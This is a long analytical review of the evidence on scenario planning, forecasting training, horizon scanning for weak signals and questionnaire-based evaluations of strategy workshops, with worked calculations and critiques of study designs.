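Mellers and colleagues also report scores at different stages of the questions that stayed open for at least a month. They used Brier's original formula, which adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome. Scores run from 0 to 2, and someone who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions gets 0.5. The table averages their first-year figures across the three ways of working.

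| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Scenario training lowered the error by about 9% in the first week but by very little after that, and in the last week teams with scenario training did slightly worse than untrained teams. Probability training lowered the error by more than 10% throughout. The early benefit of scenario training is only weak evidence that imagining different futures helps most when people know least, because the differences are small and the researchers did not test this pattern.

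Training also improved calibration. All the groups were overconfident, and the untrained forecasters were the most overconfident. This only weakly supports Schoemaker's claim that scenarios reduce overconfidence, because the researchers tested both kinds of training together.

This is the best randomised evidence that some form of scenario thinking improves forecasts of real events. Its main limit is that questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and none for more than 418, while Shell's planners were considering investments that took fifteen years to pay off. The study also lacked a comparison group that spent 45 minutes learning something else, so some of the benefit could have come from people taking the task more seriously after any instruction.

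The researchers dropped scenario training after the first year and randomly assigned the people who had received it to probability training or no training, so the experiment cannot show whether the benefit of scenario training lasts. They kept developing the probability training, and Chang, Chen and colleagues found in *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) that it improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% over four years.

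Training did not help with every surprise. One question was whether a clash at sea would kill someone before the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly the past frequency of such clashes, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coastguard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone. These scores correspond to steady forecasts of about 15% and 19%. A single question is weak evidence about the training, but this one illustrates how a method that improves average accuracy can do worse on a rare event.

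### Why the two findings are compatible

Tetlock's experts became less accurate after working through scenarios, while the Good Judgment volunteers became more accurate after learning to use them. The most likely reason is that the volunteers' module taught them to avoid the mistakes the experts had made. It included instructions to check that their probabilities added up to 1 and a warning against predicting too much change.

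The tasks also differed. Tetlock's experts had to judge every branch of a large tree, while the volunteers answered one precise question at a time, could ignore unhelpful scenarios, and saw their own Brier scores. Any of these differences might explain the results. Researchers could separate them by giving one group scenarios, another lessons in coherent probabilities, a third both, and a fourth neither.

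Wack's planners did not assign probabilities to whole scenarios, so his method does not include lessons in coherent probabilities. The volunteers' success is therefore weak evidence for a Shell-type workshop. Tetlock's exercises suggest what could go wrong if managers leave such a workshop thinking that every future they discussed has become more likely, though the exercises are not a direct test of one either.

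### Turning scenarios into questions

In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), Scoblic and Tetlock propose combining scenarios with forecasts. They think scenarios leave too many possibilities open, while forecasts answer questions that are too narrow. A RAND report described four possible Chinas in 2050: triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. An American official who has to prepare for all four is not much better off than before. A forecaster can estimate the chance that a naval skirmish will kill two Americans by December, but the official wants to know how much of a threat China will be in twenty years. Even the best forecasters do little better than random guessing on events three to five years away.

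Scoblic and Tetlock propose writing a cluster of short-term questions for each scenario. Each question must be precise enough that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking for clarification. For "Triumphant China", they suggest asking whether China would control the island of Itu Aba at the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its state broadcaster would have more viewers in Africa than Voice of America. If good forecasters raise their estimates on most of the questions in a cluster, officials should take that scenario more seriously.

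Scenario planners already choose indicators to watch, but Scoblic and Tetlock see two advantages in their own version. Precise wording makes it harder for people to find signs of whichever future they have in mind. Officials can also act when the probability of an event rises, without waiting for it to happen.

The method depends on choosing questions whose answers distinguish between scenarios. China did not take Itu Aba in 2020, and its economy grew by a little over 5% in 2023, so the answer to both questions was no. Suppose an analyst gave each of the four scenarios a 25% chance, and thought that growth above 10% had a 5% chance under "Triumphant China" and a 1% chance under the others. After the answer no, the probability of "Triumphant China" is

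(0.25 × 0.95) ÷ (0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.99) ≈ 24%,

which is almost no change. If the question had asked about growth above 5%, and the analyst had put the chances at 90% and 40%, the answer would have been yes and the probability would have risen to 43%. The same growth figure can therefore count slightly against a scenario or strongly in its favour, depending on where the analyst sets the threshold. Scoring can show that forecasters are good at answering the questions, but it cannot show before 2050 whether the questions were good signs of what China would become.

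RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus have turned the idea into a procedure. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman break each scenario down into driving forces and signals, then write questions about the signals, choosing those whose answers would be most useful for the decision. As the forecasts change, planners revise the scenarios and brief officials again. The team calls the approach exploratory, and its summary includes no comparison with scenarios or forecasts used alone. Good Judgment, the forecasting company that Tetlock co-founded, promotes the 2020 article alongside an offer of its own forecasts and training. The proposal is sensible, but it needs a test by people with no commercial interest in it.

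### Kahn's innovations and America's energy

Another way to test scenarios is to compare old ones with what happened. In *The Year 2000*, Kahn and Wiener described a "surprise-free" world and several variations on it, some more integrated, some more inward-looking and some in greater disarray. These categories are so broad that almost any history of the late twentieth century would fit one of them.

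The book also listed 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought very likely by 2000, which are much easier to check. Richard Albright had a panel judge them in 2002 and found that about 80% of the predictions about computers and communications were right, but fewer than half of those in other fields. If "very likely" means at least 80%, Kahn and Wiener were well calibrated on computers and communications and badly overconfident about the other fields. However, the accuracy of these forecasts is little evidence of whether their scenarios were useful.

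National energy scenarios are a better test because they give a range for a quantity that governments measure. In 1974, a Ford Foundation project published *A Time to Choose*, which gave three scenarios for American energy use in 2000.

| Scenario | Energy use in 2000 (quadrillion British thermal units) |
|---|---|
| Historical Growth | 187 |
| Technical Fix | 124 |
| Zero Energy Growth | 100 |
| What happened | about 99 |

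Actual energy use ended up just below the bottom of a very wide range. A manager who took the middle scenario as the best guess, as managers at Shell tended to do, would have been about 25% too high. The lowest scenario was almost exactly right about the quantity, but it assumed a deliberate national policy to stop the growth of energy use, which the United States never adopted. Much of the slowdown came instead from higher prices, more efficient machines and a shift away from heavy industry.

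The Ford project still did better than most forecasters of its time. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) reviewed long-term forecasts of American energy use made between 1950 and 1980, and found that most were too high and that the forecasters had underestimated their own uncertainty. A utility that tested its plans against all three Ford scenarios would at least have considered a future in which it needed few new power stations.

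### Global Trends and the pandemic

The US National Intelligence Council publishes a report called *Global Trends* every four years, around the presidential inauguration. The November 2008 report, which looked ahead to 2025, warned of a pandemic caused by a new, highly contagious respiratory disease. It named China and Southeast Asia as likely places of origin and bird flu as the most likely cause, but also mentioned coronaviruses like the one that causes SARS. In one of the three scenarios in the January 2017 report, a pandemic in 2023 sharply reduced travel and slowed world trade, as Covid-19 did in 2020.

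The pandemic was therefore within the range of futures the council covered, and the description was good. Whether the council showed unusual foresight is less clear. There were four influenza pandemics between 1918 and 2009, or roughly 4% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one in the 17 years from 2008 to 2025 is

1 − 0.96¹⁷ ≈ 50%.

A fairly mild pandemic, swine flu, began only months after the 2008 report. If only a disaster like that of 1918 counts, with a chance of about 1% a year, the cumulative chance is 16%. Anyone who knew the history could have given the same general warning. The council deserves more credit for its details about the type of disease and its effect on travel, although epidemiologists had been saying similar things since SARS.

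The scenario's warning was correct, but the government was not ready. Scoblic and Tetlock describe the United States as "fundamentally ill equipped" for Covid-19, despite enormous spending on national security. If a scenario's purpose is to improve decisions, this one largely failed.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a dated scenario of rapid progress in artificial intelligence, written with the stated goal of predictive accuracy. It has two endings but only one main path, so it is closer to a forecast than to one of Wack's sets of scenarios. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) put the overall pace of progress in 2025 at 65% of the scenario's, which means that developments that take 12 months in the scenario take about 18 months in reality. Giving every prediction equal weight would have produced 75%. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026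 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. In November, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. From this, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo and his colleagues are grading their own work, but *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) also ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period. Todd relies on their figure for the overall pace, but he also checked revenue. The scenario has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year.

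### Is a hit rate a fair test?

Many scenario planners would reject this scoring because they never meant their scenarios as predictions. *The Methodological Basis for Low Carbon Scenarios* (Hughes, 2011) reviewed 13 attempts to classify scenarios and found that some scenarios describe probable futures, some possible ones and some preferable ones. In some projects, what people learn while writing the scenarios matters more than whether the scenarios are reliable. Kahn wrote about nuclear war partly to help governments avoid it, so he would not have counted peace as a failure. French planners described a future they wanted, so its arrival might show that they had persuaded people rather than predicted well.

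These are good reasons not to count how many scenarios came true, but weaker reasons to ignore whether the outcome fell within their range, at least when planners say that their set marks the bounds of what might happen. Coverage alone is too easy a test, because a team could always pass it with a range too wide to be useful, such as energy use from zero to 1,000.

The interval score penalises a forecast range both for being wide and for missing the truth. For a range meant to contain the truth 90% of the time, the score is the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the truth falls outside it, and lower scores are better. If the Ford Foundation's planners had meant their scenarios as such a range, the scenarios would have scored 87 + 20 × 1 = 107. A narrower range of 120 to 190 would have scored 70 + 20 × 21 = 490, and a very cautious one of 50 to 250 would have scored 200.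 The planners gave no such percentage, so these scores are only illustrative, but future teams could easily state one.

Planners who want their predictions scored also have to give up some familiar excuses. Tetlock's hedgehogs often said that their predictions had nearly come true, or that they had been right to err on the side of caution. According to Collins, they almost never excused rivals' failed predictions in the same way. When Tetlock adjusted the scores for these defences, the hedgehogs still did worse than the foxes. Experts also remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had, so anyone scoring scenarios should work from the original documents.

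The fairest comparison is with what the same people would have expected without scenarios. Shell's scenario books allow a rough version of this comparison for the oil price. In January 1971, the highest price the planners could apparently imagine for 1975 was $10.25 a barrel below the actual price. Two years later, after the scenario work, the highest price in their book was $6.85 below it, a shortfall one third smaller. Some of that improvement must have come from two more years of news about the oil producers, which Shell's competitors could also read.

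## Whether scanning for weak signals gives warning

People usually apply Ansoff's idea of weak signals through horizon scanning, a systematic search of many sources for early signs of change. Scanners often publish their findings, so anyone can check years later how the signals developed. A full test would count hits, false alarms and misses, and measure how much time people had to act, but most reviews do only part of this.

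### A conservation scan ten years later

In his 2006 State of the Union address, President George W. Bush announced a programme to introduce biofuels, and the European Union followed with similar policies. Conservationists had not discussed the possible environmental harm, which became apparent only much later. Sutherland and Ockendon (2019) recall in *Conservation issues on the horizon* that this oversight led William Sutherland, a conservation scientist, to organise the first global conservation scan in 2009, because he thought his colleagues could have foreseen the problem if they had been looking for it. Sutherland and his colleagues have repeated the scan every year, on an annual budget that was still only £9,000 in 2019.

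The organisers use a version of the Delphi technique. Sutherland, Brotherton and colleagues, in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2025*, describe how they chose that year's topics:

1. Thirty-two scientists, practitioners and policymakers consulted more than 600 people, and each submitted between two and five little-known issues. After merging duplicates, they had 92.
2. Each participant privately scored all 92 for novelty and possible impact. The organisers gave out the list in three different orders, in case people tired towards the end.
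3. The organisers took 36 of the highest-ranked issues to a workshop. Before it, each participant researched up to four issues that somebody else had submitted.
4. Participants discussed the 36 issues and scored them again. The 15 with the highest median ranks made the final list.

In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) traced the development of the 15 topics from 2009 in scientific papers and the news. Five had become widely known and had widespread effects, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile sensors to monitor the environment. Six had moderate effects, one had a low effect, and three had not emerged. Sutherland and Ockendon write that almost all the issues grew in importance, which is a generous summary because four of the 15 had come to little or nothing.

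The success rate is 73% if moderate effects count and 33% if only widespread ones do. Because there are so few topics, the second figure is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 58%. Some of the reviewers had organised the original scan. The reviewers measured attention as well as effects, and synthetic meat is in the top group although people still eat very little of it.

Microplastics are a better example of a useful warning. Scientists had known about them since at least 2004, so the scanners did not discover the problem. But an official who read the list in 2009 would have been warned six years before the United States banned plastic microbeads in rinse-off cosmetics in 2015.

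The review can be used to count false alarms but not misses, because it started from the topics on the list. It also doesn't show whether the scoring helped. The organisers reject dozens of issues in each scan, and if 11 out of every 15 of those also grew, choosing the list at random would have worked as well. The organisers could check this from their own records.

In *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa*, South African conservationists report that their 2020 scan identified the risk of diseases that spread from animals to people before the Covid-19 pandemic. But they had not considered how a pandemic would affect conservation, so they did not know what to prepare for.

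### Choosing what to look back on

The global team also looks back ten years in its annual scans. In the 2025 scan, Sutherland and his co-authors say that their review of 2015 covers issues "correctly identified as increasing in impact". A list of successes does not show the success rate, although in other years the team has also mentioned issues that did not develop.

One of the 2015 successes is doubtful. The scanners reported an expectation that 2% of the world's passenger cars might be electric by 2020. Sutherland and colleagues write that adoption far exceeded this, because about 5% of the cars sold in 2020 were electric. But the cars sold in one year are a small part of all the cars on the road. About 10 million electric cars were in use at the end of 2020, roughly 1% of the world's fleet. If the 2% referred to the fleet, it was about twice the true figure.

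Scanners can also look wrong because people acted on their warnings. The 2016 scan warned of unregulated fishing in the central Arctic, which international agreements then partly averted, according to Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025). Anyone judging the scan by the disasters that followed would count this warning as a false alarm. But it is hard to credit the scan with the result, because the five countries around the Arctic Ocean had already signed a declaration against such fishing in July 2015, before the scan came out.

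### New medicines and devices

Health services scan for new treatments so that they can assess them before hospitals start buying them. The most complete test of any scanning system comes from this field. *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (Simpson, Hyde and colleagues, 2004) evaluated the National Horizon Scanning Centre, Britain's main early warning system for health technology, as doctors evaluate a diagnostic test. The study compared the centre's predictions with experts' opinions, three to five years later, of each technology's impact.

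The centre had flagged 71% of the technologies that proved important and correctly passed over 73% of those that did not. But only 14% of its flags were right, so false alarms outnumbered hits by about six to one. This is the base-rate problem: most flags were wrong because few technologies became important, about 6% as implied by these rates. A flag raised that chance to 14%, and the absence of a flag lowered it to 2%.

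A manager would find this useful for cheap responses, such as commissioning a briefing, but not for expensive ones. The 71% is also very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 92%, which is what five hits out of only seven important technologies would give. The calculation also includes only technologies the centre had made predictions about, so it leaves out any that the centre never noticed.

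Simpson and colleagues add that the experts' opinions were an imperfect standard. They also say that the main purpose of early warning is to help control how fast hospitals adopt new technology, so a warning may itself reduce a technology's impact. Some of the false alarms may therefore have concerned technologies that would have had more impact without the warning.

Later reviews from health services measure less. In England, the Innovation Observatory tells the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) about medicines that are close to approval, and NICE advises on which treatments the health service should fund. In *Closing the loop between horizon scanning and health technology assessment*, Khan, Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues (2023) followed 693 topics that the Observatory had submitted since April 2017. By November 2021, 70 had led to published guidance. Work on another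 137, or about 20%, had stopped, usually because the company withdrew its application for approval or did not submit evidence. Most of the rest were still in progress.

These signals were fairly strong. The observatory finds medicines in clinical trial registers and in meetings with their makers, and it submitted its briefings 17 to 20 months before the expected approval. If a fifth of these well-documented products drop out, scanners who work from vaguer signals should expect far more of theirs to drop out.

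Spanish scanners identified 338 technologies other than medicines between 2016 and 2023. Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues (2025) report in *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* that, in a preliminary analysis of those found through the three main sources, 31% later received a full assessment. The scanners had identified all of these three years beforehand. That is a useful lead, but officials may have assessed some technologies because the scanners had flagged them, and anything flagged in 2022 or 2023 had little time to be assessed. Counting misses would require checking all the assessments for technologies the scanners had overlooked.

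Ng, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *PD156 Scanning The Right Horizons*, compared a Canadian agency's list of the top ten trends with 20 technologies that their own agency in Singapore had assessed. Fourteen of the technologies belonged to a field on the list. This shows that the two agencies agree, but they may both be following the same fashion.

| Scan | Signals that came to something | Counts false alarms? | Counts misses? |
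|---|---|---|---|
| Global conservation, 2009 | 5 of 15 widespread, 6 moderate | Yes | No |
| British health technology | 14% of flags | Yes | Only among technologies it had assessed |
| English medicines | 10% with published guidance, most undecided | Partly | No |
| Spanish health technology | 31% later assessed (main sources) | Partly | No |
| Singaporean health technology | Not measured | No | No |

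The percentages are not comparable, because each review defines success differently. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* notes that the field still has no standard guidance on reporting how scanners identify, select and rank technologies.

### How software finds weak signals

Singapore's agency collected 1,703 technologies in four years, far more than a panel can discuss in a workshop. Software can do the first sorting. Early systems counted keywords and citations, while later ones group phrases by meaning. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BackTrend*, used a procedure that shows the usual steps, with an added check on what happened next:

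1. **Collect documents.** They took 25 topics in artificial intelligence that had become established by 2024, such as large language models, and gathered about 278,000 papers published since 2019.
2. **Group the topics.** A language model picked out up to two narrower research topics from each abstract written before 2024. Software then merged topics with nearly the same meaning.
3. **Look for low frequency and fast growth.** For each topic, they calculated the share of each year's papers that dealt with it. The topic had to be rare at first, then grow roughly exponentially without fading before the end of 2023.
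4. **Check the outcome.** The topic's share in 2024 had to be at least 1.2 times its earlier peak. Because researchers often rename a topic as it matures, the team counted 2024 papers that cited the early ones instead of searching for the old name.
5. **Have experts filter the results.** Two researchers examined the 125 topics that had passed and ended up with 66.

Suppose a topic appears in 2 of every 1,000 papers in 2020, 4 in 2021, 8 in 2022 and 16 in 2023. At the end of 2023, it looks like a perfect weak signal. If it reaches 20 per 1,000 in 2024, it passes the fourth step, but if it reaches only 17, it was a false alarm.

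A scanner working in 2023 could not have carried out the fourth step, so the most important figure for someone who wants a warning is the share of topics that pass the third step and fail the fourth. Zhou and his colleagues used the procedure to build an answer key for testing language models, not to measure its false alarms. They note that researchers usually evaluate detection software with case studies or indirect measures of a trend because they lack verified lists of early signals.

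The experts rejected almost half of the candidates, although all of them had grown quickly and kept growing. This suggests that word counts alone are a poor guide. Low frequencies are also noisy, since one productive laboratory could double a topic's count from two papers to four.

### Language models tested on old evidence

In a back-test, researchers give a system only the evidence that was available on some past date and compare its answers with what happened later. Zhou and his colleagues gave seven systems the name of an established topic and asked for at least ten early signals that had preceded it, using evidence from before 2024. They scored the answers by precision *P*, the share of suggestions that were right, and recall *R*, the share of the real signals that the system found. The F1 score combines the two:

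F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*).

The best system, DeepSeek-R1, scored 10.1%, and the others scored between 4.4% and 6.6%. These scores look worse than they are because many lists in the answer key contain only one signal. A system that finds that signal with one of ten suggestions has a recall of 100% but a precision of 10%, so its F1 score is only 18%. Across the whole benchmark, a system that found every signal with ten suggestions per list would average about 33%.

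The best system's first ten suggestions included only 18.5% of the real signals. Systems often suggested a neighbouring research problem, or described the right one too generally.

Some of the apparent false alarms may have been good answers. Two people examined 100 suggestions that were not in the answer key, and one judged 57% of them defensible and the other 49%. But the test was easier than real scanning, because the systems started with the topics that had become important, whereas Ansoff's managers have to work those out. Some of the models had also been trained on text written after 2023, and the researchers could only instruct them not to use it. Stronger models have come out since, so the scores may already be out of date.

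More searching did not always help. One system found 6.6% of the signals without searching, 18.2% with up to eight rounds of searches and 10.4% with no limit on rounds. This result comes from one system on a small benchmark, but it gives reason to doubt that a firm will get better warnings simply by reading more.

A second back-test, in astronomy, distinguishes knowing what a field discusses from knowing where it is going. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) tested systems that proposed research questions from evidence before a cutoff date. Later papers took up nearly all the questions a language model wrote on its own, and its wording was the closest to theirs. But later research answered these questions no more often than questions made from random templates. Systems that first looked for tensions in the old evidence, then used a language model to turn them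 into precise questions, did better, even for a period after the model's training had ended. The samples were small, at 48 to 125 cases per figure.

The result applies to human scanners too. A weak signal is a useful warning only if it is specific enough that later events could prove it wrong. Someone who lists "new attitudes to energy" as a signal will find plenty of later articles on the subject, whatever happens.

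### Why firms dismiss signals

Most evidence for Ansoff's three filters (what a firm monitors, how its managers think and who would lose power) comes from well-known failures. In *Building Hyper-Awareness*, Raj Krishnan Shankar and two colleagues cite Nokia and smartphones, Xerox and the graphical user interface, Kodak and digital photography, and the toy company Mattel and girls' changing tastes. They say all four companies were good at detecting signals but poor at making sense of them.

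Those examples count against the idea that scanning is enough, but they don't show which filter was responsible. A Kodak engineer built a digital camera in 1975. Kodak's managers may have misunderstood the technology, or they may have understood that it would destroy film sales. They may also have seen no profitable way to respond, like the managers of Beta Co.

In *How to Make Sense of Weak Signals* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2009), Paul Schoemaker and George Day ask why so many clever people missed the signs of the American mortgage crisis. Edward Gramlich, a governor of the Federal Reserve, had warned in 2001 about lenders who lured people with poor credit into mortgages they could not afford. In 2002 the investor Warren Buffett called derivatives "financial weapons of mass destruction". Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and others carried on despite these warnings. Schoemaker and Day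 conclude that managers who recognise and reduce their own and their organisation's biases are less likely to be taken by surprise.

The warnings were real, and Schoemaker and Day name people who acted on them, such as the hedge-fund manager John Paulson, who made $15 billion in 2007 by betting against subprime mortgages. But Schoemaker and Day picked their examples after the crash, and the early warnings did not include a date. A bank that stopped mortgage lending when Gramlich spoke would have given up about six years of profits, and its directors might have replaced the chief executive long before the crash showed that the decision was right. Paulson had a much shorter wait because he spotted the problem only in 2006.

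The case supports Ansoff's view that information alone is not enough, since every bank could hear what Gramlich and Buffett said publicly. It is weaker evidence of bias, because at the British centre's rate of false alarms, a manager who dismissed every flag would be right 86% of the time. To show that bias filters out signals, researchers would have to find that managers dismiss signals more often than the evidence justifies, or that they dismiss unwelcome signals more often than equally uncertain welcome ones.

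*Compensating for perceptual filters in weak signal assessments* draws on interviews with 13 top managers who had outperformed others, and confirms earlier conclusions that perceptual filters affect how managers deal with signals. Without interviews with less successful managers for comparison, it cannot show that handling the filters well led to the 13 managers' success. In *Mental Models of the Environment Particular to Weak Signal Analysis*, van Veen, Ortt and Badke Schaub raise the more basic problem that earlier researchers usually assumed the signals they studied were weak, without checking that the managers saw them that way. If the managers thought a signal was clear, their response to it is little evidence of how people handle vague information.

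*How Vigilant Companies Gain an Edge in Turbulent Times*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, draws on research into 118 companies. The most vigilant companies decided systematically where to look and which questions to ask, then tracked the most interesting signals until they were clear enough to act on. Their tools did not set them apart. This fits Ansoff's advice, but a company can be vigilant and still not get a warning in time.

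### Small trials as a graduated response

Shankar and his colleagues studied something close to graduated response at a large German mobility company. Since 2016, a special unit there has looked at hundreds of start-ups a year and matched a few with the company's departments for short trial projects. A trial costs far less than a new product line, and the department learns from it whether a technology deserves more money.

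The company ran 139 trials, which led to about 15 innovations in its products, services or processes, roughly one for every nine trials. Other trials exposed dead ends, which is also useful if a trial is cheap. The researchers found that managers learned about different kinds of signal in different ways, such as moving closer to a signal's source or using what they had learned to change where they looked next.

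They classified 91 of the trials as close to what the company already knew and 48 as distant from it. Ansoff's mentality filter would produce this pattern, since the departments helped to choose the start-ups. A sensible preference for projects that the company has the skills to use would also produce it, and the figures are consistent with both explanations.

The study shows that a company can spend a little on many uncertain signals and drop most of them. It does not test whether this gave the company earlier warning or better results, because it does not compare the company with a similar one that waited for clearer information, or with the start-ups that the departments turned down. One of the researchers also worked for the company.

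None of the studies described here tests graduated response itself. A researcher could test it with a management game in which information about a threat improves over several rounds, as it did for the plastics maker before the oil embargo. Some players would have to wait for precise information, some could commit everything at once, and some could increase their spending in stages. The game would need to include many threats that come to nothing.

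## Evaluations of workshops and public foresight projects

Managers seldom let researchers randomly choose who attends a strategy workshop, so most evidence from real organisations comes from questionnaires that participants fill in at the start and end of a scenario project. Thomas Chermack of Colorado State University co-wrote eight of the 21 papers in Gökmen's review, and most of those eight use this method. His team usually runs the projects it studies, following the standard procedure with a two-by-two grid.

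### Questionnaires before and after

In *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style*, Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016) twice surveyed 170 scenario planning participants from ten American organisations about how they make decisions. Participants rated 25 statements, such as "I make quick decisions", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and received an average score for each of five decision-making styles. Another 44 people, who did no scenario planning, also answered twice.

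| Style | Participants before | Participants after | Comparison group before | Comparison group after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational (logical, orderly) | 3.78 | 2.71 | 2.97 | 2.96 |
| Intuitive (relies on hunches) | 2.91 | 4.02 | 2.68 | 2.66 |
| Dependent (seeks advice) | 2.85 | 3.57 | 2.89 | 2.96 |
| Avoidant (puts decisions off) | 2.36 | 1.67 | 2.31 | 2.77 |
| Spontaneous (decides at once) | 2.54 | 1.85 | 3.01 | 2.94 |

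The effect sizes for participants ranged from 0.73 to 1.51. An effect size is the change divided by the standard deviation, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. The changes in similar studies of systems thinking were small to medium, according to Gökmen.

A decision style is supposed to be a habit, so it is surprising that a few workshops changed it this much. The rational scale includes statements about planning carefully and double-checking facts. Participants mostly agreed with these statements before the workshops and slightly disagreed with them afterwards. Bodin and colleagues welcome this as a move towards more intuitive and creative decisions, but few companies would want managers who check their facts less. The participants may have been describing the workshop they had just attended, where the researchers had encouraged them to imagine, rather than how they make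 decisions at work.

The comparison group is a weaker control than it seems. It consisted of people who were willing to answer twice, and they started far below the participants on the rational scale, so the two groups were probably different kinds of people. The comparison group's avoidance score also rose by 0.46 points, while the participants' fell by 0.69, so 40% of the 1.15-point difference between the groups' changes comes from people who attended no workshop.

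Chermack's group has also studied organisational learning and creative climate. Haeffner, Leone and colleagues (2012), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Perceptions of Learning Organization Characteristics*, surveyed 133 people in ten American companies. After scenario planning, participants rated their companies higher on six of seven aspects of organisational learning; the exception, Gökmen reports, was continuous learning. Chermack, Coons and colleagues (2015), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Perceptions*, compared four organisations that did scenario planning with four similar ones that did not, and found some significant changes in creative climate only in those that did. According to Gökmen, people there saw more risk-taking, freedom, trust and humour, but no more support for new ideas and no more debate, although scenario planning is meant to make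 managers argue about the future.

Two later studies had different results. Chermack, Lindsey and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Perceptions of Organizational Agility*, asked 42 people in four organisations how well their employer notices and responds to change. After four months of scenario work, none of the four average scores had moved by more than about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers had planned for 45 people, but the sample was still large enough to make a change of half a point very unlikely. However, they collected the second set of answers at the end of the last workshop, before any organisation had had time to respond to anything, so an increase in agility would not be expected by then.

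*The Effects of Scenario Planning on Perceptions of Work Engagement* (Chermack, Freshwater and colleagues, 2020) found that participants reported more energy, dedication and absorption in their work after scenario planning, with effect sizes of about 0.6. The researchers had recruited comparison groups, but so many people dropped out that the comparison data were unusable. A 2014 study that used a different engagement questionnaire found no significant effect. The agility and engagement studies may describe the same projects, since both involved 42 people in four organisations.

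The clearest adverse result comes from four organisations that were already going through painful changes. In *The effects of scenario planning on participant perceptions of grief*, Marquitz, Badding and Chermack (2016) expected scenario planning to reduce grief among staff, but reported grief rose significantly. Gökmen mentions that the workshops may have ended too soon. The participants may also have seen more clearly what they were about to lose, as the managers of Beta Co did, or grief might have risen anyway as the changes went ahead. Consultants rarely publish results that contradict their own hypotheses, as this one did.

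Chance alone cannot explain the positive results. The studies of decision style, learning, agility and engagement used a total of 19 scales, and 14 of these changed significantly. If scenario planning had no effect and the answers varied only at random, about one scale would have changed significantly. The reason the participants' answers changed is much less certain.

### Why participants' answers are weak evidence

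People who have spent several days on a project with friendly researchers have reasons to say that it changed them. They want the time to have been worthwhile, they know what the organisers hope to hear, and they have just learned the vocabulary that the questionnaire uses. A little goodwill is enough to produce a respectable result. Suppose a workshop has no effect, but everyone marks their answers half a point higher out of politeness. If the standard deviation is 0.8 points, the effect size is

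0.5 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 0.6,

about the same as in the engagement study.

Goodwill does not explain all the results, because participants reported no gain in agility and more grief. People can also underrate what they have learned. A manager who learns how complicated the oil market is may rate his understanding of it lower even though it has improved, and a questionnaire would record this as a failure.

Participants may rate a workshop highly because they are grateful for it, and a comparison group that simply continues its normal work does not control for this. The comparison group would need to spend the same number of days on something else, such as an ordinary strategy meeting with an equally good facilitator. It would also help to ask both groups again six months later, and to have someone other than the facilitator collect the answers.

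In a workshop Gökmen describes, participants said that their understanding of a problem had changed, but tests before and after showed no significant improvement in their shared understanding. Laboratory results are also a reason for caution about such self-reports, since the Turkish students who found best-case and worst-case scenarios useful made worse forecasts with them.

Observers can also find disagreements that participants have not resolved. Van 't Klooster and van Asselt followed a scenario project at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research. Scenario teams are supposed to agree on what their two axes mean, but this team used three contradictory interpretations. It never settled the matter and issued several publications that treated the axes differently. If a researcher had asked, many participants might still have said that the project had given them a common language.

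Wack's central claim was about mental models, and the questionnaires hardly test it. In a 2012 study that Gökmen reviews, Glick, Chermack and others measured "mental model styles", such as a tendency to look at problems in terms of finance or efficiency. Participants paid more attention to efficiency after scenario planning, and those with a financial outlook changed their opinions least. But Wack wanted to change what managers believed about the world, such as whether Iran would keep increasing its oil production. A manager could change that belief and still look at problems in terms of money. Researchers could test Wack's claim more directly by asking managers, before and after scenario planning, what they expect particular governments, customers or rivals to do and why.

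Chermack's team acknowledges many of these limits. Chermack and Nimon (2013), in *Drivers and outcomes of scenario planning*, linked scenario work to a learning culture and to intuitive and dependent decision styles, but noted that they had not assigned participants at random and had measured only perceptions. Balarezo and Nielsen (2017), in *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention*, criticise the whole field more harshly. They searched 409 articles, kept the 137 with a theory, empirical data or a detailed case, and found insufficient evidence of benefits to individuals and organisations. They call the field "Populist Science", meaning that it has high practical relevance but low rigour.

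### Better contacts, but no new policy

Researchers can check for new contacts, joint projects and changes in policy after a workshop more easily than they can assess a style of thinking. Zegras and Rayle (2012), in *Testing the rhetoric*, examined whether scenario planning helps organisations work together on urban policy. According to Gökmen, participants were more inclined to collaborate afterwards, and people who already knew each other had a chance to renew contact. The workshops had less effect on participants' understanding of how the whole system fitted together, and some did not change their opinions about policy.

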